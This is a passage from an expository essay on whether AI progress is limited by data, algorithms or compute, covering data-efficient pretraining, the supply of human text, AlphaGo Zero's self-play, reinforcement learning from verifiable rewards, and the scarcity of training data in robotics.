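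Gülbahar and colleagues used more compute without adding parameters by running the text through the same layer repeatedly. With 10 million words of training data, 16 repetitions worked best, and the model's average score on three tests was slightly higher than that of the best ordinary Transformer (46.2 compared with 45.1). They also found that the best size for an ordinary model depends on the test. Grammar scores stopped improving at fairly small sizes, while scores on a test of knowledge about the properties of things kept improving in larger models, at least with 50 million words or more. They suspect that larger models do better on that test because they can memorize more.

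### Whether researchers neglected these methods

Researchers knew about heavy penalties and ensembles long before large language models. Kim and colleagues point out that some of the best models for the Penn Treebank, a tiny dataset by today's standards, used both. Developers of large models then settled on much weaker penalties, often copying the setting from GPT-3. This was reasonable while new text was plentiful, because training on it was usually a better use of compute than repeating old text.

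Slowrun's tenfold gain within weeks is what we would expect in a neglected field, though part of it reflects a weak starting point, since the standard recipe was never meant for scarce text. BabyLM seems to point the other way, because its recent progress has been modest after four years of effort. However, BabyLM limits how often a model can repeat the data, which rules out much of what produced Slowrun's gains. Researchers probably neglected ways to use more compute to make up for scarce data, but there is less sign that they overlooked a way to learn much more from a single pass through the text.

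A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has taken in 230,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old, and a tenfold improvement in data efficiency would still leave a factor of 23,000. Since the model also knows far more than a child, working adults are a better comparison. Someone who hears 7 million words a year and reads for an hour a day takes in about 500 million words by the age of 40, which is enough to become a doctor or an engineer. No model trained from scratch on 500 million words can do either job. Evolution and the senses may account for part of the human advantage, but current training methods don't reproduce it.

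### The supply of human text

Better use of data will matter more if developers run out of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) forecasts that the largest training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text, as many now do.

That period has begun, and whether the text has run out depends on how much of it is usable. The pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text is eight times as large as a 30-trillion-token training set. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that compute for pretraining grows fourfold a year and web text by 3%. If developers keep dividing extra compute evenly between parameters and tokens, they will need twice as much text each year and will use up the pool in about 2029, after three doublings. Training on everything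 four times would delay that by two years. But the pool includes spam, duplicates and pages of product codes. If only one token in eight is worth training on, developers have already reached the limit.

A data shortage has not stopped pretraining from improving, since the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. The faster fall could be due to better methods, text that isn't public, or synthetic data, which Villalobos and colleagues listed as a possible way around a shortage.

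Using far more compute on the same text can't do much for the largest training runs yet, because a laboratory that already needs all its chips to train on 30 trillion tokens once can't increase its compute 10,000-fold. The approach is feasible in specialized fields where good text is scarce. Kim and colleagues took an existing model with about 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. Part of the gain came from better settings and from repeating the text, and the original model had already been trained on a great deal of text. But a single pass through the 4 billion tokens by all eight models takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of a frontier run, so a large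 laboratory could do the same for hundreds of subjects.

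## Whether a learner can produce its own knowledge

A learner that runs short of human text can try to make its own training material. The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. It became stronger than any person without studying any human games.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program a single neural network that takes any position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

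Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 simulations. These favour moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves the search has rarely tried. The program then chooses a move according to how often the simulations used it. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the positions after it looked so good that 800 of the 1,600 simulations chose it. The search then gives it 50%. After the game, the training program adjusts the weights to bring the network's 10% closer to 50%, and its forecast closer to the actual result. For each position it minimizes

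loss = (z − v)² − sum over the moves of (π × log p) + a penalty for large weights

where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's forecast of z, π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. Earlier versions also searched ahead, but as Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explains, AlphaGo Zero was new in learning from the results of its searches. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network something better to learn from.

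The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and produced 29 million games.

| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
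| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison, because it used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but also had human games and hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Human knowledge therefore gave Master no advantage in the end, but removing it made less difference than the new design, since Master was already 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained old and new network designs on one fixed set of games, and found that two design changes added about 600 points each.

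Silver said afterwards that algorithms matter much more than big data or massive computation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. AlphaGo Zero needed far fewer games than its predecessor's 30 million, and it ran on four chips where the predecessor used 48. But it used those four chips only to play matches. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, producing its 4.9 million training games in three days would take about 1,500 such four-chip machines. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The algorithm made human games unnecessary, but it learned much less from each game than a person does.

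### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the result as evidence for his side. People had developed their knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to children from an early age, yet the program got stronger when its developers discarded all of it. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's theory, such accumulated knowledge should have prevented rapid gains. He also stressed that in about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any person. He had not expected this and had lost money betting against it.

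The result shows that AlphaGo Zero did not need people's knowledge of Go, but not that knowledge was unnecessary. The program had to rediscover much of what people knew from its own experience, including standard corner sequences that professionals play, before finding variations that it played more often.

Hanson replied with his comparison to earthquakes, arguing that one big gain is weak evidence about how often big gains occur. He had made a fuller case on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2016, when Yudkowsky offered the original AlphaGo as evidence. He argued that a Go program has a narrow range of abilities, like most software products, and that a small team can sometimes improve one product a great deal. So even a large gain in one Go program was not clearly unusual for software. He asked for statistics on many software projects to show whether any kind of AI software departs from the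 usual pattern. He said a general AI would need to be competent at almost everything an economy does. That would make it more like a nation, and nations grow steadily because no single innovation matters much to them.

Later programs weakened the objection about narrowness a little. In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, and the resulting program, AlphaZero, beat leading programs at both. But these games suit the method because their rules are exact, a computer can simulate play perfectly with little computation, and there is a clear winner. Self-play also supplies an opponent of equal strength, so the challenge grows as the learner improves. MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, planned its moves without being given the rules, but it still needed a perfect simulation of each game to practise in.

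Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system. He suggested that Hanson could now fall back on the claim that the wider world is full of facts that even a very fast learner would struggle to pick up, but he thought that claim was dangerous to rely on. It seems more reasonable than he allowed, since no amount of self-play could reveal which drugs interact badly.

### From Go to mathematics and code

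Mathematics and programming share some of Go's advantages. A computer can check whether a numerical answer is right, whether code passes a set of tests, or whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the result of such a check serves as the reward, as the result of the game does in Go.

In a common version, a pretrained model writes, say, 16 solutions to a problem. A checker scores each one 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If four pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing solution gets 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in passing solutions more likely and those in failing ones less likely.

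If all 16 solutions pass or all 16 fail, each one is average and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 15% of groups of 16 include at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about 0.16% do. Training therefore needs problems near the limit of what the model can do. In Go, the program's opponent provides these automatically, but in mathematics someone has to find them or build a system that does.

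The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to copying AlphaGo Zero's method in January 2025, when it trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. But AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the game, while R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost certainly including many worked solutions.

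### GPT-4o and o3

Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 suggests how much this kind of training can add, because their pretraining losses are nearly equal. GPT-4o has a capability score of 127 and o3 has 149, according to Kaplan's article of 4 December 2026, which used the losses that Pachocki had published two weeks earlier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the original index, Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147, close to Anthropic's 149.

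| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Epoch AI, models without this kind of reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would be nearly four years of progress at that pace. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher.

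Reinforcement learning probably doesn't account for all 22 points. The o3 model reasons at length before it answers, so it also uses more computation per question. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the scores came from tests with different settings. OpenAI also measured the losses on its own code, so equal losses don't guarantee that the models had equal knowledge of everything else.

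The history of the two companies supports the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suggests that each company sped up when it took up large-scale reinforcement learning. Others attribute the later acceleration to AI agents that help with development, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

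### Whether the training adds ability or brings it out

A higher score doesn't show whether a model has gained a new ability or has become better at using an old one. Raschka's view that post-training gives a model access to its knowledge favours the second explanation. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested it by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

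1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance on two others. With one attempt at each, it solves 0.4 of the ten on average, but with 256 attempts at each it almost certainly solves eight. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on six problems and no chance on the other four. It then solves 5.4 on average with one attempt at each, but never more than six with any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when both had many. The original models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, so the training seemed to favour reasoning they could already produce.

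One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some solutions to hard problems and found sound reasoning in most cases. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning another model judged correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME however many attempts it had. Luck is a much weaker explanation for the programming results, because a wrong program rarely passes a good set of tests.

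The training runs may also have been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems of several kinds. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed on every attempt and the trained one nearly always succeeded. Training helped most on the tasks where the original model did worst. On some mathematics tests, however, the trained model could solve a narrower range of problems than the original, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

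Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested more directly whether a model could gain a new ability. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model became better at applying three or more, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. In another controlled experiment, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found that reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities mainly on problems slightly too hard for it, and that the gains carried over to a new setting only if pretraining had included a little relevant material.

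These findings can be reconciled. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 100,000 attempts, far too rarely for reinforcement learning to work on it directly. If the model first practises on one-step problems until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time. The pretrained model already got each step right some of the time, but the ability to solve the whole problem is, for practical purposes, new. A tiny chance of success is also a poor reason to say that a model "could already" do something, because a program that picked letters at random would have a tiny chance of writing any proof.

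### Theorems that nobody had written down

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that no training text could have contained. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n yes-or-no variables can be true. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Better algorithms had cut this to roughly 1.3^n, which still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT must take exponential time. In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose running time grows more slowly. According to Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the company's model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

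This is especially strong evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have read. Many papers had assumed the hypothesis to prove that other problems were hard, so a model that followed its training text would have treated the hypothesis as probably true.

The second result settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. A rotation of ordinary space about an axis keeps the axis's points on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space widely used in physics, has a smaller closed subspace that is invariant. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that constructs an operator with no such subspace.

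Both results depend on a great deal of mathematics that the systems had learned from existing work. The systems didn't have to invent Hilbert spaces or the theory of algorithms, and in the 1970s and 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built similar counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces. Nobody has obtained results like these from a system that started, as AlphaGo Zero did, with only the rules and a way to check its work.

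But human specialists had the same literature and had failed for decades. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler refutations of the hypothesis within days, so people evidently knew enough to refute it once they knew what to look for. They had lacked an argument, and finding one took a better search through existing mathematics. Accumulated knowledge was probably necessary for these discoveries, but a lack of it had not delayed them.

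### Synthetic data and practice environments

Developers can also have programs or models write training data. Some problems are much easier to create with their answers than to solve. For example, integrating a complicated function is hard, but differentiating one is mechanical, so a program can differentiate random functions to produce integration problems with known answers. In 2019 Guillaume Lample and François Charton at Facebook trained a Transformer on millions of such problems. It solved more of their test integrals than commercial mathematics software did, although the test problems came from the same kind of generator as the training problems.

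Synthetic data works much less well for arbitrary facts. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model writes 1,000 new pages with the same frequencies. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a second model trained only on those pages can't learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on earlier models' output over several generations lose rare material first. Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this, but doesn't supply facts that the text lacked.

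A different objection is that practice environments for reinforcement learning are another way of covering more of the world. A laboratory that once bought text about booking a flight now pays engineers to copy a booking website and write a program that checks whether the model booked the right flight. If every skill needs its own environment, developers are still supplying knowledge one area at a time. Epoch AI gives this objection some support. It found that AI progress clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

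The reply is that an environment defines success and leaves the learner to find out how to achieve it. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo Zero used them to find strategies that no person had known. One proof checker can serve most of mathematics. Neither provides coverage in the same sense as a library of worked examples. A copy of a booking website is closer to such a library, because it teaches a limited set of skills and the next website may need its own copy. Office work seems to involve many more tasks of that kind than mathematics does, so the objection is stronger there.

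In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that learning from human data is approaching its limits in fields such as mathematics and science, and that future systems will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The system might not have got started without the human proofs.

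Silver and Sutton want such systems to keep learning for years from measurements of the real world. A health assistant, for instance, could use a person's resting heart rate and hours of sleep as its reward. Developers would no longer need to build a separate environment for every task, but feedback would arrive more slowly than in self-play. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games a second, each with a definite winner. A health assistant that recommends an earlier bedtime may have to wait weeks for any change in heart rate, and even then a holiday might have caused it.

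## Robotics as a test where data are scarce

Robots also have to learn from slow real-world feedback, and they start with far less recorded experience than language models. Developers train both in much the same way, with large Transformers, pretraining on varied data, and then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But hardly anyone has recorded what their hands do, whereas people have filled the internet with text. Even a written recipe includes the step of folding in the egg whites, but not how hard to press on the spoon. Robotics is therefore fairly close to an experiment that keeps the algorithm and removes most of the data.

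If accumulated knowledge is the limit, robots should lag far behind chatbots, catch up about as fast as people collect data, and do best in situations that resemble the data. If the learning algorithm is the limit, more recordings should help less than hoped, while a better algorithm could learn a task from a few examples, as people do. If computing power is the limit, robots should first learn the skills that computers can simulate well, because developers can use more compute to run more practice in simulation.

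Some robotics researchers strongly support the knowledge view. In *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics* (2026), Joel Jang, a researcher at Nvidia, argues that every major breakthrough in AI is ultimately due to data, and that human experience is the only source of data large enough to train robots.

### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg's 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates the shortage of robot data in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. Reading 250 words a minute without a break for that long would cover 13 trillion words, or about 17 trillion tokens, which is a realistic size for a modern training set. The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of covered about one year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of the same size would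 take 100,000 years.

Those recordings came from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and the position of every motor. Eight hours of this work produce only eight hours of data, Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in an interview that The Robot Report published as *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

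Time is a crude unit for the comparison, because an hour of towel folding and an hour of reading contain very different things. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence (not the Levine who worked on talkie), estimated a much smaller gap on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. He said his company's dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on text and images together.

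Robotics companies are also collecting data faster. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, Eric Jang (2026) estimates that they train on several million hours of first-person video of people, several hundred thousand hours from hand-held grippers, and tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation. A million hours is about 114 years. If the first-person video counts, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to between 100 and 1,000.

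People need far less than any of this. An 18-year-old has been awake for only about 100,000 hours and can load a dishwasher in a stranger's kitchen. This is good evidence that a better learner could manage with less data, although teenagers also have a sense of touch, a body that evolution has adapted to handling things, and the chance to see the results of their own actions.

Goldberg's remedy is what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. A robot that sorts packages can use a learned model for tasks that vary, such as recognizing where to grasp a package, and geometry to calculate the joint angles that bring the gripper there. Engineers can test and repair each component separately. Such a robot is reliable enough to sell before anyone has solved the general problem of handling objects, and it records data while it works. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of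 data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages.

This plan resembles Lenat's hope that handwritten common sense would enable Cyc to learn for itself. Goldberg's version has a better record, because the sorting machines already do useful work. But a robot can learn little about making a bed from 22 years of parcel-sorting data, so the approach has to spread from each task to similar ones. Goldberg also accepts Sutton's Bitter Lesson in the long run and expects learned systems to overtake the engineered parts.

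### Data that nobody records

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, who has built robots for decades, argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He objects to plans by Tesla and the start-up Figure to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people at work, because video shows where the hands go but not what they feel.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long.

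Brooks also argues from the history of AI that speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded by learning from data that looked raw but that engineers had first prepared in ways that suited people. Speech systems usually split sound into frequency bands, a technique that owes much to telephone industry research on which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks start with the pixels arranged as a picture. Language models receive text, which people invented to carry language across time and distance. No comparable technology exists for storing and replaying touch, so Brooks thinks nobody yet knows what data to give the learning algorithm.

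The match experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first seems. The woman did light the match, and a robot that took 28 seconds over a seven-second task would still be useful in many places. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips and could still feel the rest of her hand. The historical argument is stronger evidence that preparation helped than that it was necessary. Newer image networks have dropped much of the built-in structure that Brooks describes, and with enough data they do better without it.

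Brooks also thinks the algorithms are wrong. Most robot models map current sensor readings to immediate actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. So Brooks doesn't expect more of the same data to be enough, and wrote that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Many leading robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned to answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output motor commands. One such model, π0.7, combines Google's open Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters, and an "action expert" with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

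When such a model is told to clean up the kitchen, it may first use the camera images to generate a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the plate". The action expert turns that instruction and the images into a rapid stream of numbers that control the robot's joints. The model learns this mostly by imitating recordings of what a person steering the robot did in each situation.

Simple imitation can go badly wrong. Suppose half of the demonstrators steer the gripper 10 cm to the left of a vase and half steer it 10 cm to the right. A model that minimizes its average error will choose the middle and hit the vase. Levine's models avoid this with a method called flow matching. The training program takes a recorded action a and a random number z, mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1, and gives the model the result:

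x = (1 − t) × z + t × a

The model learns to predict a − z, the direction from the random number to the action. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from a new random number and follows its own predictions in small steps. Some starting points lead left of the vase and others right, but very few lead to the middle.

Pretraining on the web supplies what Levine calls prior knowledge. The model can already recognize a sponge and tell roughly where it is in a picture. It can also make sensible guesses about situations that robots rarely meet. For example, it can predict that walking past a sign warning of a slippery floor may lead to a fall, without having fallen itself. The web supplies much less information about how to move, so pretraining makes up for only part of the shortage of robot data.

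### Why walking came first

Developers can produce simulated data as fast as their computers allow. Understanding AI, a newsletter that ran a series on robots in 2026, reports that practically every company making humanoids teaches them to walk in simulation. Figure had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times, rewarded the attempts that went well, and copied the result to a real robot, which could then walk. Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

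Walking is well suited to training in simulation because the robot mostly has to deal with the ground and its own body, which its makers have measured. Developers vary the terrain at random during training so that a real pavement will resemble ground the robot has already practised on. A robot that misplaces a foot slightly can usually correct the error with its next step.

Handling objects is less forgiving. Suppose a robot holds a 400-gram glass of water between two fingers. The glass weighs about 4 newtons, and friction can hold up at most

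2 × μ × F,

where F is the force with which each finger presses and μ measures how well the surface grips. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, pressing with 5 newtons can hold 5 newtons, which is enough. If the real glass is wet and μ is only 0.3, the same grip holds 3 newtons and the glass falls. Always pressing harder would save the glass but crush a paper cup. A person feels the slip and tightens their grip, as Brooks would point out. Goldberg adds that objects also bend slightly and touch the gripper at changing points, and that errors of less than a millimetre can matter.

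Rewards are harder to find as well. A robot that moves at random will sometimes stumble forward, but it will almost never hammer in a nail. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a model to hammer in simulation. Rewarding only complete success didn't work. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, the model learned in 50 hours, though it held the hammer awkwardly, partly because the simulator modeled friction incorrectly. With 25 human demonstrations, a very small amount of accumulated knowledge, it learned in about six hours and used a better technique.

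Researchers at Ai2 have since used simulation to teach robots some kinds of object handling. They generated 5,704 hours of movements in 94,200 simulated settings, and a real robot trained on them could, for example, put an apple on a plate. They used only rigid and hinged objects, and describe cloth, rope, food and tight fits as open problems. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, thinks skills learned in simulation will carry over to the real world if the simulations are varied enough, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic.

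This order of progress supports the compute view, but only for skills that can be simulated accurately. For other skills, more computing power mostly produces more practice in a simulation that gets the physics wrong.

### Recordings of people

Goldberg calculates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would close a third of the gap. But flat video doesn't show exactly how fingers moved in three dimensions, and Goldberg expects the problem of recovering that motion to remain unsolved for the foreseeable future.

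Levine has a different doubt about video, which is that a model without a task may not learn what is useful in it. Someone who watches a year of sport on tape and only then learns that they have to play tennis will not play well, because they didn't know what to look for. Similarly, a model that tries to predict everything in a street scene could use most of its capacity on the clouds. In text, by contrast, people have already picked out what matters to them. Levine hopes that a model with a task will focus on the useful parts of a video.

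In the essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine extends the doubt to every substitute for robot data, including simulation and data from hand-held grippers. A substitute helps to the extent that the model treats it like real robot data. A more capable model is better at telling the two apart, so what it learns from the substitute may carry over less. Developers can hide the differences, but that also removes information the model could use. He concludes that substitutes should supplement real robot data but can't replace it.

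Later results support only part of this argument. Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, reported in December 2025 that its models became able to learn from videos of people as it scaled up their pretraining on varied robot data. This fits Levine's view that substitutes should supplement robot data, but not his worry that more capable models would benefit less from them. Eric Jang used to think that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now says that a model can learn broadly from other data and then needs only a little from the robot it will control, which he calls one of the most profound discoveries of recent years.

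### What more data has bought

The most careful measurements are still for single tasks. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. In one experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations of pouring water with each of 32 bottles, trained models on different parts of this data, and tested them on eight new bottles. Human testers scored each stage of the task out of 1. Models trained on eight bottles scored above 0.8, and those trained on all 32 scored above 0.9.

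Performance followed a rough power law in the number of objects and places. More demonstrations with the same object or in the same place soon stopped helping. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend about 32 places, each with a different object and 50 demonstrations. Four people following this plan collected enough data in one afternoon for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. The robots then succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places.

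At two person-afternoons a task, 10,000 tasks would take roughly 40 person-years, which a large company could easily afford. But a 90% success rate is too low for most jobs. If the shortfall from a perfect score halves each time the number of objects quadruples, as the scores for bottles loosely suggest, cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 would take 100 times as many objects. Real work also combines tasks in ways that nobody can list in advance, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether a model could carry out a new task.

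Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, covers many tasks at once. The company trained on 270,000 hours of handling recorded in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. For a given task, the error in predicting the next movement followed

L(D) = (Dc/D)^α,

where D is the amount of pretraining data and Dc and α are constants that depend on the task. In blind tests on real robots, more pretraining data also led to more successes. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 7 billion kept getting better, so data and compute were useful only together. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume.

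The error on Generalist's own curve was still falling as the data grew, which doesn't support the company's declaration that data no longer limited robotics. The change was that the company could now buy more data.

In April 2026 Generalist released GEN-1, a model trained on half a million hours of data from cheap recording devices that people wore while they worked. None of the pretraining data came from robots, and the model then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. The company compared success rates on three tasks.

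| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for the knowledge view, because the main difference between the first two columns is the pretraining. Improved methods probably explain a lot of the rise from 64% to 99%, since failures became 36 times rarer while the data had not quite doubled. Suppose a task succeeds whenever the robot's hand ends up close enough to the right spot, and its errors follow a bell curve. The second rise would then require cutting the typical error by a factor of 2.8. If error fell with more data at the rate the corrected scaling law for language models gives for text, an exponent of 0.37, the extra data would cut it by only about a fifth. Robots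 may not follow the same curve, but theirs would have to be far steeper for the data to explain the gain. Generalist credits the gain to more than data, listing more compute, better pretraining, reinforcement learning and new techniques for running the model.

### Practice and new combinations

Physical Intelligence has taken a similar path with more robot data. In April 2025 the company presented π0.5, which could tidy up in homes that were not in its training data. It then let robots practise. *A VLA that Learns from Experience* (2025) compares this to learning to assemble boxes: a teacher shows the basics, then corrects the learner's mistakes, and then the learner practises alone. The training method, Recap, used reinforcement learning to make robots faster and more reliable at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso.

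A robot makes many clumsy attempts as it practices, and a model that imitates them all will become clumsy. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a way to use these attempts anyway. The developers label each recording with how fast and how well the robot performed, so the model learns what both good and bad attempts look like. When the robot works, they prompt the model for a fast, high-quality attempt. This single model matched the separate specialist models trained with Recap. Mixing all the data without labels gave poor results, so the change in method made more of the data usable.

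The company also tested whether π0.7 could go beyond its training data. When asked to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model did part of the job after some false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. A search of the training data found only two of the company's own recordings involving air fryers, plus some from a public dataset, and they looked quite different from what the robot did. The model had apparently combined them with other skills and with what it had learned from web data.

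In another test, π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its laundry data came from a much smaller robot. It succeeded as often as human operators did when they first tried the task with those arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice at steering robots. Transfer like this makes data on one robot useful for many others, so the training data need not be as complete as the knowledge view might suggest.

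### Other reasons robots could lag

Poor hardware, as well as scarce data, could explain why robots have trailed chatbots. One way to check is to have a person operate the same robot. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the hardware was good enough. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital that robots with simple grippers could have been chopping vegetables long ago if they had been intelligent enough, and that software still couldn't match a human operator. But in the laundry test, π0.7 matched operators who were new to the arms, so the software may have caught up on a few tasks.

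The test has a limit, since an operator may fail only because they get no touch feedback from the gripper. Brooks notes that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Hardware probably doesn't keep today's robots from folding shirts, but it could well keep them from lighting matches.

Buyers also expect more reliability from a robot than from a chatbot, whose user can ignore a bad answer and ask again. When a robot drops a phone, someone has to pick it up. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, or about 1,860 phones in an eight-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, it would fail about 19 times per shift. At GEN-0's 62% rate, it would fail about 700 times. Robots could look further behind than they are, because a skill has little commercial value until it is nearly perfect.

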